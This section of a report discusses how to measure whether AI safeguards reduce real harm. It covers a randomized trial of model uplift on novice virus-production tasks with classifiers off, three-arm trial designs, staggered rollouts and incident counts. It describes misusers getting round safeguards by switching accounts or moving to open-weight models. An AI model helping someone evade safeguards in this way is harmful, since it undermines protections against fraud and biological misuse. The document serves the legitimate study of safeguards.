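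### Trials with safeguards on and off

A safeguard on a model can prevent only the harm that the model would have added. Researchers call what a model adds to people's abilities "uplift", and can measure it by giving the model to some people and not others.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used the models.

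Four of the 77 people with the models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models may have helped with some individual tasks. With the models, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% without them, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

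The trial does not show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% of people with the models and 19% of those without them to complete the sequence. Because so few did, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People might also achieve more with newer models or more skill at using them. Hong and colleagues say the result should not be used as a worst-case estimate.

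The trial also does not show what safeguards prevent. The models' safety classifiers (filters that look for dangerous content) were switched off, and no group used models with the classifiers on. Even a perfect filter would have prevented almost nothing among these participants if uplift was close to zero, but it could have prevented up to half of the successes if the models doubled the success rate.

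A trial with three groups could measure this directly. One group would use only the internet, another would also have a model without safeguards, and the last would have the same model with them. The share of the uplift that the safeguards prevent would be

(success without safeguards − success with safeguards) / (success without safeguards − success with internet only)

If the success rates were 13.2% with a model without safeguards, 9.9% with a safeguarded model and 6.6% with no model, the safeguards would have prevented half of the uplift. But a study would need nearly 1,500 people in each group, about 19 times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 13.2% and 9.9%.

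Researchers could use fewer people if they counted progress through the steps of a task as well as final success. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Progress is a surrogate for success, though, and some people who get further still never finish. Researchers could also choose tasks that more people can complete, provided the tasks still resemble the dangerous ones.

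The participants' behaviour matters as much as their number. A law-abiding volunteer may give up after the first refusal, which would make a filter look more effective than it is against someone determined to cause harm. The trial would also miss displacement, where people switch to another model, if participants could use only one. A fourth group could start with the protected model and be allowed to switch to any other, including open-weight models. If this group did as well as the group with the unprotected model, the safeguards would have made one product harder to misuse without making anyone safer.

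### Rollouts and incident counts

Even a large laboratory trial does not show whether fewer people are harmed outside the laboratory. AISI's tests, the two retraining studies and Hong and colleagues' trial did not measure real-world harm. Developers could measure it for common kinds of misuse, such as fraud, while introducing a new safeguard.

In a staggered rollout, a developer might switch on a safeguard for a randomly chosen tenth of users each week. Researchers would compare protected and unprotected users during the same weeks, so that a general rise or fall in fraud would not distort the comparison. Everyone would have the safeguard within ten weeks, which makes the delay easier to justify than leaving half of users without it for a year.

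People who open several accounts could distort a comparison of accounts with and without the safeguard. Suppose each group would produce 100 frauds if neither had the safeguard. The safeguard stops every fraud on the protected accounts, but the criminals move to unprotected ones, which now produce 200. The safeguard seems to work perfectly, even though the total has not changed. Randomising whole countries instead of accounts would reduce this problem, because moving to an account in another country is harder. Researchers would still need to look for frauds committed with other companies' models.

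Researchers also have to choose an outcome that the safeguard does not distort. If a developer measures misuse by reading conversations, banning an account automatically reduces the measured misuse, because there are no more conversations to read. Reports from banks or victims would be a better measure. They would be harder to connect to a particular account, but researchers who randomised by country would only need to know where the frauds took place.

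Incident counts could show longer-term trends, but the data are poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds plenty of evidence that criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how often they do so or how much damage they cause. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice include rules on reporting serious incidents. These should improve the data, but at first they may make recorded incidents rise even if the true number is falling.

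Researchers also need to know how many people use the models. If the number of users doubles while incidents rise by half, the rate per user falls by a quarter, which may mean that the safeguards are working better, even though more people are harmed than before.

Counting incidents is not a workable way to judge safeguards against the most serious dangers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a safeguard halves the number of incidents, researchers would need about 47 incidents without it and 24 with it. Testing a filter against biological attacks this way would mean waiting for dozens of attacks, which would be unacceptable.

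The alternative is to link evidence from separate sources. Researchers could take a model's uplift from one trial, the share of that uplift that safeguards prevent from another, and the number of likely attackers from the police or intelligence services. They would also need to estimate displacement, which may be the hardest number to obtain because a developer can't see what misusers do after it drives them away.
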